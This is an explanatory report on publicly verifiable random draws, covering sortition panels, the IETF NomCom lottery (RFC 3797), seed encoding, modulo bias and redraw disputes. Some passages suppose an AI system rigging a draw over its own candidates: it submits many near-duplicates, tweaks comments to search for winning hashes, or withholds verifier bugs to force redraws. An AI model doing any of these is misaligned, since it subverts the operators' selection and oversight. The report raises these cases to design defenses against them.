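A candidate that appears on the list twice has twice the chance of winning an even draw. The duplication may be intentional, as with the taxpayers who got two entries to double their odds. It can also be accidental when an AI system generates the candidates, since the system may produce the same program twice with different comments.

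Removing a duplicate after the draw can change the winner. With the seed 123456789, the remainder rule selects candidate 90 from the earlier list of 100 accepted candidates. Suppose candidates 12 and 57 turn out to be the same program. If the operator deletes candidate 57, 99 candidates remain and candidate 28 wins. If the operator deletes candidate 12 instead, candidate 29 wins. If the operator leaves both in place, candidate 90 still wins. All three decisions are reasonable, and none adds or removes a distinct program.

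The operator also has to define when two candidates count as the same. Files with the same hash certainly do, but an operator could also merge files that differ only in formatting, or programs that behave identically on a set of tests. Comparing hashes is the easiest rule for outsiders to check but also the easiest to get around, because one extra space produces a new hash. An AI system could favor a particular plan by submitting 50 trivial variations of it alongside 99 other candidates, which would raise its chance in an even draw from 1% to 34%.

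Committing the list doesn't prevent this, because the variations exist before the seed does. A designer can reduce the problem by grouping similar candidates and giving each group the odds of a single entry. The grouping method then becomes part of the weighting distribution, so the operator has to commit it, or preferably the groups themselves, along with the weights.

### Publishing the odds as numbered tickets

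Organisers of citizens' assemblies have a practical way to publish a weighted draw in advance. A citizens' assembly is a group of randomly chosen people who discuss a policy question and make recommendations. Organisers send thousands of invitations, collect a pool of volunteers, and pick from it a panel that meets quotas for characteristics such as age and gender.

The quotas usually make equal chances impossible. If 75 men and 25 women volunteer for a panel of 20 that must be half women, and everyone of the same gender has the same chance, each woman has a 40% chance of a place and each man about 13%. Software can calculate a probability distribution over possible panels that makes the volunteers' chances as equal as the quotas allow. But if the software also makes the draw, observers can't tell whether it used those probabilities.

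*Fair Sortition Made Transparent* (Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia, 2021) studies a solution that organisers had already tried in Michigan in 2020. The organisers turn the weighted distribution into a list of 1,000 panels, numbered 000 to 999, in which a panel with a probability of 0.003 appears three times. They publish the list with codes in place of the volunteers' names, then publicly draw three numbered balls from lottery machines to select a panel. Volunteers can work out their odds by counting the panels that include them. People Powered's *Panelot random selection algorithm* describes a tool that also computes the lottery first and then draws one panel. Organisers have used it for more than 40 assemblies.

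Converting the distribution to a list of $m$ panels means rounding every panel's probability to a multiple of $1/m$, which can change people's chances of selection. Flanigan and colleagues prove that, for panels of $k$ people, there is always a list that changes nobody's chance by more than $k/m$. With a panel of 40 and 1,000 numbered panels, that is 4 percentage points, and each extra ball divides this limit by ten. They also prove a second limit for pools with only $|C|$ different combinations of characteristics, which is proportional to $\sqrt{|C|\log|C|}/m$ and often tighter. They also show that in some cases a change on the order of $\sqrt{k}/m$ is unavoidable.

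The actual losses were much smaller. On 11 real pools with 1,000 numbered panels, the best method lowered the least likely volunteer's chance of selection by at most 0.0021. Two simpler methods lowered it by at most 0.0091.

Later work looks at which distribution the organisers should convert. Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, consider volunteers who lie about their characteristics to raise their odds. A method that only tries to help the volunteers least likely to be chosen can end up guaranteeing a liar a place. Their alternative penalises both very high and very low chances. Their theory calls for at least $n\sqrt{n}$ panels for a pool of $n$ volunteers to keep the method's guarantees after rounding, or about 32,000 panels for a pool of 1,000. On real data, 1,000 panels were enough to leave the highest and lowest chances almost unchanged.

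de Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, identify another open choice. Many different distributions over panels give every volunteer the same odds, so details of the software determine which one the organisers use. Imagine choosing two people from Ann, Bob, Cat and Dan. One lottery could contain only Ann with Bob and Cat with Dan, while another contains all six pairs. Everyone has a 50% chance in both, but the same seed could produce different panels. de Azevedo and Gölz propose the distribution with the most randomness (the maximum entropy) that satisfies the quotas and any required odds. There is only one such distribution, so the organisers have no discretion once they have set those requirements.

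The maximum-entropy distribution usually covers far too many panels to list. The organisers can instead publish a random sample of $m$ panels and draw one of them, but the error in each person's chance of selection then shrinks with $1/\sqrt{m}$ instead of $1/m$. For a pool of 1,000 people and a list of 10,000 panels, the probability is at least 99% that nobody's chance of selection changes by more than 2.5 percentage points.

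Sampling the panels also adds a random step before the public draw, as does "pipage" rounding, which Baharav and Flanigan used. Pipage rounding exactly preserves everyone's odds, averaged over both the rounding and the draw. An organiser who privately repeated the rounding or the sampling and published the most convenient list would break that guarantee. The published list would still show the odds that actually applied, which limits how far the organiser could skew them. Taking the random numbers for this step from an earlier beacon value would remove the opportunity to repeat it.

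An AI selection with a single winner is easier to convert than a panel. With $m$ tickets, the operator can give each candidate a whole number of tickets and keep every candidate's odds within $1/m$ of the intended value. In the example with the ties, 1,000 tickets represent the odds exactly: each of the four candidates with a score of 10 gets 100 tickets, and each of the 25 with a score of 9 gets 24 (400 + 600 = 1,000). Very unequal weights need more tickets, because a candidate with odds of 1 in 10,000 might otherwise get none. A computer can easily handle a list of a million tickets.

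If the operator publishes the numbered ticket list $N$, or its hash, before anyone can know the seed, the selection function shrinks again:

$$c = H(N, M, E, r)$$

The list already reflects the weights, the tie-breaking rule, the rounding and the treatment of duplicates, so changing any of them later can't change the winner. Outsiders can also count the tickets and see whether one candidate has suspiciously many. To check whether that number is justified, they need the scores and the formula that converted them into tickets, so the operator should commit those too.

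## Turning the seed into a choice

A published list of numbered tickets fixes which candidates are in the draw and their odds. The operator then uses the seed-to-choice mapping $M$ to select one ticket from the seed. This takes more than the single division in the remainder rule, because a real seed arrives as a row of lottery balls or a record with several fields. Someone has to decide how to read it, write it as bytes, hash it and reduce the hash to a position on the list. Each step has at least two natural versions, which usually give different winners.

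### The IETF's committee lottery

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has used a published algorithm for one of its own lotteries since the late 1990s. Each year it picks ten volunteers at random as the voting members of a nominating committee called NomCom, which nominates the organisation's leaders. Eastlake (2004), in *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection*, specifies the method, which people usually call by its document number, RFC 3797. It works like this:

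1. The chair publishes a numbered list of volunteers and names the future lotteries that will supply the seed.
2. Once the results are out, the chair writes each lottery number in decimal with a period after it and no leading zeros, so that 07 becomes "7."
3. The chair sorts each lottery's numbers from smallest to largest, joins them and adds a slash. Without the sorting, a website that lists the balls in the order drawn would give a different seed from one that lists them in numerical order.
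4. The chair joins the lotteries' strings in the announced order, as plain ASCII text. The result is the key string.
5. The chair puts a two-byte counter, starting at zero, at both ends of the key string and computes the 128-bit MD5 hash of the whole.
6. The chair reads the hash as one large number with the most significant byte first (big-endian), divides it by the number of volunteers and adds one to the remainder. This gives the list position of the first person selected.
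7. For each further person, the chair raises the counter by one, hashes again and divides by the number of people still on the list.

IETF's *NomCom 2026-2027 Confirmed 9/10 Volunteers* (2026) reports the inputs and hashes for the draw of July 2026, so anyone can check it. One of the four lotteries produced 12, 37, 6, 28, 24 and 25, which were sorted and entered in the key string as "6.12.24.25.28.37./". Dividing the first hash by 168, the number of names on the list, leaves a remainder of 20, which selects volunteer 21, Luis M. Contreras. Someone who read the hash's 16 bytes in the opposite order (little-endian, which is how most processors store numbers) would get a remainder of 86 and select volunteer 87.

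Step 7 samples without replacement, so nobody can win twice. An AI selection with one winner needs this step only if the operator also wants a reserve. The result then depends on which tickets the operator removes after the first draw. Suppose the winner held 100 of 1,000 tickets. If the operator removes only the winning ticket, the same candidate has a 9.9% chance of becoming its own reserve. Removing all 100 prevents this, but the second draw will usually give a different reserve than if only one ticket had been removed.

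### Different ways to write the same seed

The procedure has to specify the seed's source and date exactly. IETF's *NomCom 2026-2027 Volunteer Selection Process* (2026) names each lottery, the date of the draw and how many numbers to read, such as "the seven numbers (6 plus bonus)" from New Zealand's Lotto. The previous year's chair had to change the dates after receiving feedback. According to IETF's *NomCom 2025-2026 Volunteer Selection Process* (2025), the new dates put every lottery after the period for contesting the list.

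The count of numbers matters because the bonus ball can be handled in different ways. Eastlake's 2004 example ignores it. In 2026, the chair sorted it in with the other numbers. A later example by Eastlake treats it as a separate source, with its own slash in the key string. All three methods are sensible, but they produce different key strings and therefore unrelated hashes.

Decimals cause similar trouble. Hoffman (2023) proposed a simpler method that uses the closing value of the FTSE 100 share index, always written with two decimal places, as in "7623.10". Eastlake's rules remove trailing zeros, which would give "7623.1". Hoffman's sample program also converts the text to hexadecimal and hashes the hexadecimal spelling, so a programmer who hashed the text directly would get a different answer from the same name and index value.

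A randomness beacon avoids most of these problems because it publishes a single value in a fixed format. But a drand record contains a round number, a signature and a random value computed from the signature, so the operator still has to specify which field to use. If it is the random value, the operator also has to specify whether to hash its 32 bytes or the 64 hexadecimal characters that represent them on a web page.

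### Two versions of one algorithm

Naming a published algorithm doesn't fully determine the selection if the algorithm has more than one version. RFC 3797 replaced RFC 2777 in 2004. One change lengthened the counter to two bytes, so the two versions hash different strings and can select entirely different people from the same list and lottery results.

In 2005, the committee's chair, Ralph Droms, cited the old version, RFC 2777, when announcing the draw. When asked about this, Droms explained that the IETF's rules didn't prescribe a particular method and that it seemed better to stay with RFC 2777 than to "change in mid-process". Droms also reported mistakenly posting a version of the list that left out one volunteer, Lou Berger.

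Keeping the announced version was the safer decision, because a chair who can switch to a newer document after the seed is public can choose between two sets of winners. However, Eastlake's own history of the committee, published in 2024, wrongly lists the 2005 selection under RFC 3797, so anyone who used it to replay the draw would run the wrong algorithm.

The history appears in a proposed revision of RFC 3797, also called *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (Eastlake, 2024). The revision replaces MD5 with HMAC-SHA-256, a function that combines a key and a message into a 256-bit hash. The key is the string of lottery numbers, and the message for an ordinary draw is 32 copies of the two-byte counter. Sorting, big-endian reading and the remainder rule stay the same. The draft expired on 30 December 2024, and the 2026 chair still used RFC 3797 with MD5. (MD5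 has a known weakness, which is that people can construct two files with the same hash. This matters little here, because nobody gets to choose the lottery results.)

The draft also shows how hard it is to specify a mapping in prose. Its instructions call for HMAC-SHA-256, but its worked example describes the hashes as MD5 in one place and SHA-256 in another. The instructions tell the user to sort the values from every source, but the code sorts only whole numbers, not decimals. The draft says that the code resolves any ambiguity. An operator should likewise commit the program itself, along with a test seed and its correct result, so that outsiders can check that their copy works.

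### The order of the list

A seed selects only a position in the list, so an operator who can still reorder the list once the seed is known can guarantee that any given candidate is chosen. If the seed selects position 90, the operator puts the favourite there. This works however good the seed and the hash function are.

An operator who has to use a respectable order still has some freedom, though less. The seed 123456789 selects position 90 on a list of 100 candidates. Their file names might be the numbers 1 to 100, and the operator might have promised only to publish the list "in order".

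| Order | Start of the list | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 1, 2, 3 | Candidate 90 |
| Numerical, highest first | 100, 99, 98 | Candidate 11 |
| Alphabetical, as many computers sort file names | 1, 10, 100, 11 | Candidate 9 |
| Alphabetical, reversed | 99, 98, 97 | Candidate 18 |

The operator could also sort by file size, creation date, score or content hash. Ten such attributes, each in ascending or descending order, give 20 lists. If these behave like independent draws, there is about a 46% chance that at least one list selects one of the operator's three favourites among the hundred candidates.

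Publishing the list with its numbers solves the problem. Publishing an unnumbered set of files doesn't, even if every file has a hash.

### Remainders that favour the top of the list

Dividing the seed by the number of candidates and using the remainder to pick the winner gives exactly equal odds only if the number of possible seeds is a multiple of the number of candidates. For example, if there are 100 candidates and the seed is a byte with 256 equally likely values, remainders 0 to 55 each come from three values and remainders 56 to 99 each come from two. Each of the first 56 candidates therefore has a 1.17% chance of winning, and each of the others has a 0.78% chance.

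The bias shrinks quickly as the seed grows. With a 256-bit hash and 100 candidates, the odds of any two candidates differ by less than one part in 10⁷⁵. The remainder rule is fair enough for any practical purpose if the operator applies it to a full hash of an unpredictable seed. The bias returns if the operator keeps only the first byte or two of the hash to make the example easier to follow.

Rejection sampling removes the bias completely. For 100 candidates, the operator takes 7 bits of the hash, which gives a number from 0 to 127. If the number is below 100, the operator uses it to select a candidate. Otherwise, the operator discards it and takes another 7 bits. Aspnes (2020) points out in *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* that each attempt succeeds at least half the time, whatever the length of the list. Here the success rate is 78%.

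No method that uses a fixed number of bits can give every candidate equal odds for every list length. As Aspnes explains, equal odds require the same number of bit strings to lead to each candidate. The number of strings is a power of two, which can't be divided evenly among 100 candidates, for example. Rejection sampling therefore needs a rule for where further bits come from, such as the rest of the hash followed by a new hash with a higher counter. The operator has to commit that rule too, because "discard and try again" would otherwise let the operator choose among several new values.

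### The same seed in a different library

Many programmers would skip all this and pass the seed to a ready-made sampling function. The result then depends on the function's internal method, which its developers can change.

For example, Ottoboni and Stark (2018) showed in *Random problems with R* that the random sampling function in R, a widely used statistics package, was biased. R generated a random fraction between 0 and 1, multiplied it by the length of the list and rounded down. The fraction could take only about four billion values, which don't divide evenly among the items on most lists. For lists of just under 2³¹ items (about two billion), some items could be almost twice as likely to be chosen as others. R-devel's *bias issue in sample() (PR 17494)*, a message to R's developers, reported that out of a million random whole numbers up to about 1.2 billion, 570,946 were odd and 429,054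 were even.

Ottoboni and Stark recommended rejection sampling. The R Project (2019) made it the default in version 3.6.0 and kept the old method as an option for reproducing old results. With 100 candidates, the new method barely changes the odds, because the old bias was at most about one part in 20 million by Ottoboni and Stark's formula. But the new method does change which candidate a given seed selects.

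Even the version number may not be enough. In R-SIG-Mac's *set.seed* (2020), Adrian Dușa reports running R 3.6.2 on an old Mac and a new one, setting the seed to 12, and shuffling the first ten letters of the alphabet. The old Mac gave an order beginning a, h, i, and the new one gave b, g, c. A reply on the list showed that switching R to its old sampling method reproduces the old Mac's result. If the letters had been candidates, a would have won on one computer and b on the other.

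Default random number generators also differ between languages. *Randompack* (Jónasson, 2026) lists them. Python's built-in module uses the Mersenne Twister, while NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical work, uses PCG64 and plans to move to a newer variant. PyTorch, a machine learning library, uses the Mersenne Twister on an ordinary processor and Philox on a graphics card. "Seed 42 in Python" can therefore mean several different draws. Jónasson wrote a library that gives matching results across languages and machines, but it's intended for simulations. For a public draw, a standard hash function such as SHA-256 is simpler, because it gives the same output for the same bytes in every language.

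### Giving each candidate its own score

No choice of hash or library can fix the weakness in the software-update example, where the remainder rule let one candidate's verdict determine which of two others was selected.

An alternative, which dates back to at least 2006, gives each candidate a separate random score. *A Verifiable Random Selection Process* (Thomson, 2023) describes it as an option for the IETF's lottery. The operator hashes each candidate's label with a key derived from the seed, and the candidate with the lowest hash wins. Hoffman's similar method adds the seed to the end of each name before hashing and picks the highest hash. In Hoffman's example, which uses six winners of the Nobel Prize in Literature, Kazuo Ishiguro comes first, but Bob Dylan would win if the lowest hash were picked. The operator therefore also has to commit in advance to whether the highest or lowest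 hash wins.

*NomCom selection* (Ekr, 2023), a mailing-list message, quotes Hoffman's practical reasons for proposing a new method: a colleague had trouble with an implementation of RFC 3797, and Hoffman thought the pitfalls remained in the revision. Thomson's draft has also expired.

A score depends only on the seed and the candidate's own label, so rejecting one candidate doesn't reorder the others. Thomson calls the method "marginally more robust" when a list includes disqualified options, but gives no figures. The following calculations are original and suggest that the difference is large.

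Suppose 90 of 100 candidates always pass. The other 10 are borderline, and the operator can pass or fail each one after seeing the seed. The operator can create 2¹⁰ = 1,024 accepted sets, but many of these have the same winner.

**Under the remainder rule**, if the operator rejects $j$ borderline candidates, the seed selects some position $k$ among the $100-j$ that remain. The winner's number on the original list is $k$ plus the number of rejected candidates ahead of it. That number is between 0 and $j$, so there are at most $j+1$ possible winners. Adding these up for every $j$ from 0 to $b$, where $b$ is the number of borderline candidates, gives

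$$\sum_{j=0}^{b}(j+1)=\frac{(b+1)(b+2)}{2}$$

which is 66 for $b$ = 10. The operator can't actually reach 66. For example, the formula allows for 11 winners when all ten borderline candidates fail, but there is only one way to reject all ten, so there is only one winner.

Separately counting the winners from the 90 candidates that always pass gives a tighter limit. If $j$ borderline candidates fail, $10-j$ remain, and the winner's rank among the 90 depends only on how many of those $10-j$ are ahead of it, so at most $11-j$ of the 90 can win. Adding up the smaller of $j+1$ and $11-j$ for each $j$ from 0 to 10 gives 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 36. Including the ten borderline candidates raises the limit to 46. If the borderline candidates are scattered at random, the operator can reach roughly two dozen winners on average.

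**Under the score method**, one of the 90 has the best score, and none of the other 89 can ever win. A borderline candidate can win only if it beats all 90. By symmetry, the chance that it has the best score in a group of 91 is 1/91. The average number of possible winners is therefore

$$1+\frac{b}{N-b+1}=1+\frac{10}{91}\approx 1.11$$

where $N$ is the length of the list.

| With 10 borderline candidates among 100 | Remainder rule | Individual scores |
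|---|---|---|
| Most winners the operator could reach | No more than 46 | 11 |
| Average number | About 24 | 1.11 |
| Chance that the operator has any choice | Nearly 100% | 10% |
| Chance of reaching one of three favourites that always pass | More than 50% | 3.3% |

The advantage shrinks when many candidates are borderline. If 50 of 100 are borderline, the average rises to 1.98, and if 90 are, it rises to 9.2. The score method therefore gives little protection against an operator who can rewrite the specification.

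It's also unnecessary if the operator has already committed final verdicts, because then no candidate is borderline and both methods have exactly one possible winner. It helps most when verification is too expensive to finish before the draw. (Eastlake's method gets the same average of 1.11 in that situation, provided that the chair keeps the original numbering and skips ineligible winners.)

### Weighted scores

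The score method also works with unequal odds. Let $h$ be a candidate's 256-bit hash, and convert it to a fraction $u = (h+\tfrac{1}{2})/2^{256}$, which is always between 0 and 1. If the candidate has weight $w$, calculate

$$t=\frac{-\ln u}{w}$$

and select the candidate with the smallest $t$. One way to picture this is to imagine that each candidate has an alarm that goes off at a random time, with a higher weight making an early alarm more likely. The first alarm wins. The value $-\ln u$ follows an exponential distribution, and dividing by $w$ multiplies its rate by $w$. The chance that candidate $i$ goes first is then

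$$\int_0^\infty w_i e^{-w_i t}\prod_{j\ne i}e^{-w_j t}\,dt=\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

which is exactly its share of the total weight. For example, a candidate with $u$ = 0.6 and a weight of 1 gets $t$ = 0.51. A candidate with $u$ = 0.4 and a weight of 3 gets $t$ = 0.31 and beats it. With equal weights, the candidate with the largest $u$ wins.

Computers can differ in the last digit of a logarithm, so the operator should commit the precision. Hoffman avoids logarithms by entering each candidate under several names, much like the numbered tickets in the previous section. In Hoffman's example, the Orange party, with 27 legislators, enters as Orange1 to Orange27, and the party with the best single hash wins.

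Weights also affect how much control the operator has. A borderline candidate with weight $w$ has probability $w/(w+W)$ of beating all the candidates that always pass, where $W$ is the combined weight of those candidates. If ten borderline candidates have a weight of 9 each and the other 90 have a weight of 1, the average number of possible winners rises from 1.11 with equal weights to 1.91. The weights also have to be fixed numbers. If they depend on each candidate's rank among those accepted, as in the example where each weight was a percentage lower than the one before, rejecting one candidate changes the weights of others.

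### Labels chosen after the seed

When each candidate gets its own score, the labels matter as much as list order does under the remainder rule. Thomson requires the operator to announce all the labels before the seed is known. An operator who could add a candidate afterwards could keep trying names until one won. Against 100 existing candidates, trying 10,000 names would succeed about 99% of the time. Renaming an existing candidate would work just as well.

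The change may even be invisible. Thomson warns that two labels can look identical on screen but consist of different characters. For instance, é can be one character or an e followed by an accent. The two versions have different hashes, so a candidate with such a label has two possible scores. Plain numbers from the committed list are the safest labels.

If the seed has too few possible values, someone can also choose a label before the draw that improves their chance of winning. Hoffman estimates that the last three digits of the FTSE 100 provide about 10 bits of randomness, or roughly 1,000 values, and that someone with a free choice of name could gain at most about 0.1%. That is about right for someone who bets on one particular closing value, but a longer search can gain more. Someone who knows the other 99 names could test a million names against all 1,000 values and keep the one that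 wins most often. If the values are equally likely, the best name will win for about 28 of them, which raises the chance of winning from 1% to 2.8%.

The search takes about a billion hashes, or a few minutes on an ordinary computer. Hoffman assumes that candidates have very little leeway over their names, which is reasonable for a list of people. An AI system that writes candidate programs has far more leeway if the label is a hash of the program, since changing a comment changes the label. A 256-bit value from a beacon prevents this search, because nobody can test a name against 2²⁵⁶ possible seeds.

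## Exceptions, corrected errors and repeated draws

Once an operator has committed the numbered ticket list and the seed-to-choice mapping, the only input still open in $c = H(N, M, E, r)$ is the exception rule $E$. Operators can easily leave it for later because it applies only when something goes wrong. But whoever decides whether something has gone wrong, and what to do about it, usually knows the winner by then. Anyone who can cancel, correct or repeat the draw at that stage can get rid of a result they dislike.

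| What happens | What somebody then has to decide |
|---|---|
| The winner turns out to be ineligible | Whether to take the next candidate, renumber the list or draw again |
| Someone finds a bug in the verifier | Whether to recheck the winner, recheck every candidate or do nothing |
| The beacon value is late or missing | How long to wait, and which source to use instead |
| The operator can't deploy the winner, perhaps because it needs too much memory | Whether that is true, and which candidate takes its place |
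| A complaint arrives late | Whether to consider it |

### Waiting for the result before reporting an error

Suppose an engineer finds a bug in the verifier a week before the draw, and the operator's policy is to fix any genuine bug and draw again. If the engineer reports the bug at once, nobody gains an advantage. But suppose the engineer wants one of three particular candidates among the hundred to win. The engineer can then wait, say nothing if one of the three wins, and otherwise report the bug to get a second draw. This raises the chance of success from 3% to 5.9% ($1-0.97^2$). Every further bug that the engineer holds back is worth another draw:

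| Bugs held back | Chance of reaching a 3-in-100 target |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3% |
| 1 | 5.9% |
| 4 | 14% |
| 10 | 28% |
| 22 | 50% |

Four bugs is a realistic number, as Lean's series of soundness fixes in 2026 showed. A single bug is usually enough to keep a few unwanted candidates out.

This is why the blog post on tax audits rejects even genuine corrections once the seed is public. Investigating the bug doesn't help, because the bug is real and the engineer's report is accurate. The engineer's only offence was to wait, and it is hard to prove when somebody first knew something. The tactic doesn't require a role in running the draw, so a contractor, a competitor or an AI system that wrote some of the candidates could also use it.

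### The IETF's repeated draw of 2006

The IETF's committee lottery ran into this problem in 2006. Its third call for volunteers set a deadline of 9 August and promised the results for 16 August. Some volunteers then turned out to be missing from the secretariat's record of who had attended enough meetings. The committee's chair, Andrew Lange, gave the secretariat time to investigate, and the list came out late.

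Lange (2006) announced ten winners from a list of 69 names. The seed came from the number of shares traded in twelve companies on 15 August. Number 8 on the list was a sitting member of the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), one of the bodies for which the committee nominates members, and the rules barred sitting members from serving. The draw had not selected this person as a winner or as one of the six reserves.

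On 30 August, Lange announced that the selection would be run again "to remove any doubt", citing the late list and the ineligible name. The new seed would come from the same twelve companies' trading the next day, and the new list would omit the ineligible name. Lange called the rerun unfair to the volunteers, some of whom were already preparing to serve, and apologised. The second results included only two of the original ten winners.

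People argued about the decision on the IETF's mailing list, mostly in a thread called *Now there seems to be lack of communicaiton here* (2006). Brian Carpenter, who had advised Lange, thought a reset was "the only way to be certain that the selection process is unbiased". Jeffrey Hutzelman gave the more specific reason that the list had come out too late for anyone to challenge a name before the random data was available. Hutzelman had considered asking for a new draw for that reason before anyone noticed the ineligible name.

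Eastlake, who wrote the selection algorithm, replied that the advice to reset was the exact opposite of the guidance in RFC 3797, which is to leave the published numbering alone and skip an ineligible person if the draw selects them. The 2006 draw had not selected anyone ineligible. Henrik Levkowetz agreed with Eastlake and pointed out that if an ineligible name justifies a reset, a chair could deliberately include one as an excuse to redo an unwelcome draw, but made clear that this was not an accusation. John Leslie (2006), in *NomCom 2006/07*, warned of "an inevitable suspicion" that somebody had disliked the result, and noted that the original winners might already have spent money on their plans to serve.

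John Klensin objected on statistical grounds that a second draw is biased if somebody sees the first result before deciding whether to keep it, though not if somebody orders the second draw before anyone has seen the first. He listed redrawing after seeing the first result separately from looking at two results and picking one, but an original calculation shows that the two give similar advantages. Suppose a person's ratings of the possible results are spread evenly from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A single draw has an average rating of 0.5. A person who may redraw once does best by rejecting anything below 0.5, which raises the average to 0.625. Seeing both results before choosing raises it to 0.667, so not knowing the second result removes only a quarter of the advantage.

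Lange could also have deleted the ineligible name and kept the original seed. By a calculation made for this report from the published hashes, this would have replaced eight of the ten winners, and Eastlake would have been one of the new winners.

Phillip Hallam-Baker, another critic of the reset, later acknowledged in *Adjusting the Nomcom process* (2006) that no option was fully satisfactory. Neither flaw was fatal by itself, but together they let an outsider suspect that somebody had added the extra name after seeing the seed. Deleting the name would have let whoever compiled the list choose between two outcomes, while a new draw gave them a second try.

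The critics were right that an ineligible name doesn't justify a new draw, since every eligible volunteer still had the same chance. The late list was a more serious problem. Skipping an ineligible name works only if outsiders know that the numbering came before the seed, and in 2006 they had to take the chair's word for it. If Lange had published a hash of the list before 15 August, there would have been much less reason for a reset.

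### The eleventh name in 2015

The committee handled its next well-documented vacancy more smoothly. Under the IETF's 2015 timetable, people had a week to object to the list before the draw and another week to challenge the result. One of the ten winners, Jean-Michel Combes, then said he couldn't serve. The chair, Harald Alvestrand, announced a plan in *Nomcom 2015* (2015) to rerun the same algorithm with the same seed and take the eleventh name.

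Alvestrand's final results list the same first ten names in the same order, and Alvestrand's announcement of the replacement gives the eleventh name as Mike St. Johns. In 2006, St. Johns had argued against the reset, explaining that the program prints extra names so that the chair can replace someone. Alvestrand did not have to decide who came next, because anybody with the list and the seed could work it out.

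This also meant Combes could have known who would get the seat. There is no sign that this influenced him, but a winner who wanted to give the eleventh person a seat could have done so by declining.

### A visa lottery and a football draw

In 2011, the US State Department voided a far larger lottery. Its diversity visa programme selects about 100,000 people a year, who can then apply for one of 50,000 visas. The regulations require a computer to number the entries, put the numbers in random order and select from the reordered list. According to the D.C. Circuit's appeal judgment in *Smirnov v. Clinton* (2012), new software skipped the reordering and selected entries almost exactly in the order they had arrived. As a result, 98% of the winners had applied on the first two days of the thirty-day entry period. Users of an immigration forum spotted the pattern on the day the results came out.

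The department closed the results page four days later, after about 22,000 winners had seen their results. It then declared the lottery invalid. According to its *Notification of selection error*, the State Department drew again from the original entries and accepted no new ones.

Some of the 22,000 sued. The earlier ruling, *Smirnov v. Clinton*, from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, records that winners had quit jobs, sold land or married because of the result. The winners argued that the selection was random because nobody had intended it. The judge replied that the law required a random process with equal chances. The winners also proposed keeping their places while the department drew only 78,000 more. The judge considered it arbitrary to let them keep their places because they had checked the website, when another 78,000 people had won but hadn't checked it in time.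 The appeal court agreed that the department had acted reasonably. By then the second lottery had winners too, and the court found that taking away their places would be at least as unfair.

The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process* (2011) found that managers had decided to replace a working commercial program in November 2010, the month entries closed. Tests of the new program checked the regional limits and the total number of winners, but not whether the order was random.

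In this case the rule was sound, but the operator hadn't followed it. If the operator has committed the program and the seed is public, anyone can correct such an error without discretion by running the program on that seed and accepting its winner. The visa lottery had no public seed, so the department had to draw again. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey et al., 2016) uses this lottery to show how an agency could prove that it applied its announced rules consistently.

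UEFA, European football's governing body, repeated its draw for the last 16 of the Champions League in December 2021. Officials draw balls by hand and use software to check which teams may play each other. The Associated Press' *UEFA voids Champions League draw after mistake* (2021) reports that officials first drew Manchester United against Villarreal, although the two had already been in the same group and couldn't meet. The officials drew Manchester City instead, but then left United out of the possible opponents for Atlético Madrid, who got Bayern Munich. In *Champions League round of 16 draw declared void*, UEFA blamed an outside company's software and announced a completely new draw that afternoon.

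Real Madrid had already drawn Benfica when the first error occurred in the 2021 Champions League draw. In a tweet quoted in FourFourTwo's *UEFA declare Champions League draw void after series of errors* (2021), the former player Michael Owen asked whether UEFA would redo the whole draw or resume from the mistake. Real argued that its pairing should stand, as Warshaw reports in *Real Madrid fury at Champions League redraw and PSG pairing*, but UEFA redid the whole draw and Real got Paris Saint-Germain. Either approach would have been fair if UEFA had chosen it before the draw, but by the time the question came up, each club could see which one suited it.

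A repeated draw can also reduce suspicion. Pep Guardiola, Manchester City's manager, said that UEFA had to repeat the draw "so it is not suspicious", according to AFP's *Embarrassed UEFA forced to redo Champions League last-16 draw after 'error'* (2021). In 2006, Leslie had expected a repeat to create suspicion. The cases differ because UEFA's error, made in front of a live audience, had denied United a chance to play Atlético, whereas the extra name in 2006 had left everyone's chances equal.

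### Rules to settle before the draw

Eastlake's proposed revision of RFC 3797 covers most of what an exception rule needs. Under its first rule, the operator includes every doubtful entry in the published list, never changes the numbers, and skips an ineligible entry if the draw selects it. If $U$ entries are doubtful, this affects at most $U$ selections. According to the IETF's *Updated Nomcom 2019-2020* (2019), the chair skipped the ninth person drawn because the committee already had two members from Ericsson, the maximum for one company. In a weighted AI selection, skipping a candidate means ignoring all of its tickets.

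Eastlake's draft requires a deadline for disputes about the list. After that deadline, the chair must reject a claim from somebody who was left off, even if the delay wasn't that person's fault. This can be unfair, but it prevents anyone from changing the list by holding back an objection until after the draw.

Complaints that the operator used the wrong inputs or ran the algorithm incorrectly need a separate deadline after the draw. These complaints are less dangerous, because a replay either confirms the winner or gives the correct one. The IETF (2014) extended this deadline by two days when the seed data arrived late, which gave people more time to check the result but no way to influence it.

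The operator also needs a rule for a missing seed. Eastlake concedes that if a source becomes ambiguous at the last moment, the administrator may have to make a reasonable choice and rely on people's trust. A randomness beacon is less ambiguous, but an operator who may switch to a second beacon when the first is unavailable could falsely claim an outage to avoid an unwelcome value. The rule should name the beacon round, a cut-off time and the backup source. Outsiders must be able to check whether the first value appeared in time, and the backup value must not exist until after the cut-off.

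### When the successor should be unpredictable

Moving to the next person in a fixed order is fine when a rule excludes the winner automatically. It works less well when somebody decides whether the winner drops out, because that person can look up who is next. Eastlake's draft separates the two situations and notes that people disagree about whether the second is a problem. The second situation comes up often enough to matter. In the 2022–23 selection, one of the first ten people didn't confirm in time, the eleventh declined, the twelfth exceeded the limit for one sponsor and the thirteenth declined, so the place went to the fourteenth.

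The draft offers an optional solution called a hash chain:

1. Before announcing the sources of the seed, the administrator picks a secret random value and hashes it repeatedly, perhaps 20 times.
2. The administrator publishes only the final hash.
3. If a winner declines, the administrator reveals the hash before that one. Anyone can hash it once and check that it gives the published value.
4. The administrator combines the revealed hash with the original lottery numbers to draw a replacement from the remaining people.

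A winner considering declining can't predict the replacement. The administrator can't choose it either, because the chain existed before the lottery numbers were drawn. But the administrator knows the whole chain and can work out every possible successor as soon as the lottery results appear. They could then tell a winner who the replacement would be, or claim to have lost the secret. A future beacon value avoids both problems, because nobody knows it when the winner drops out.

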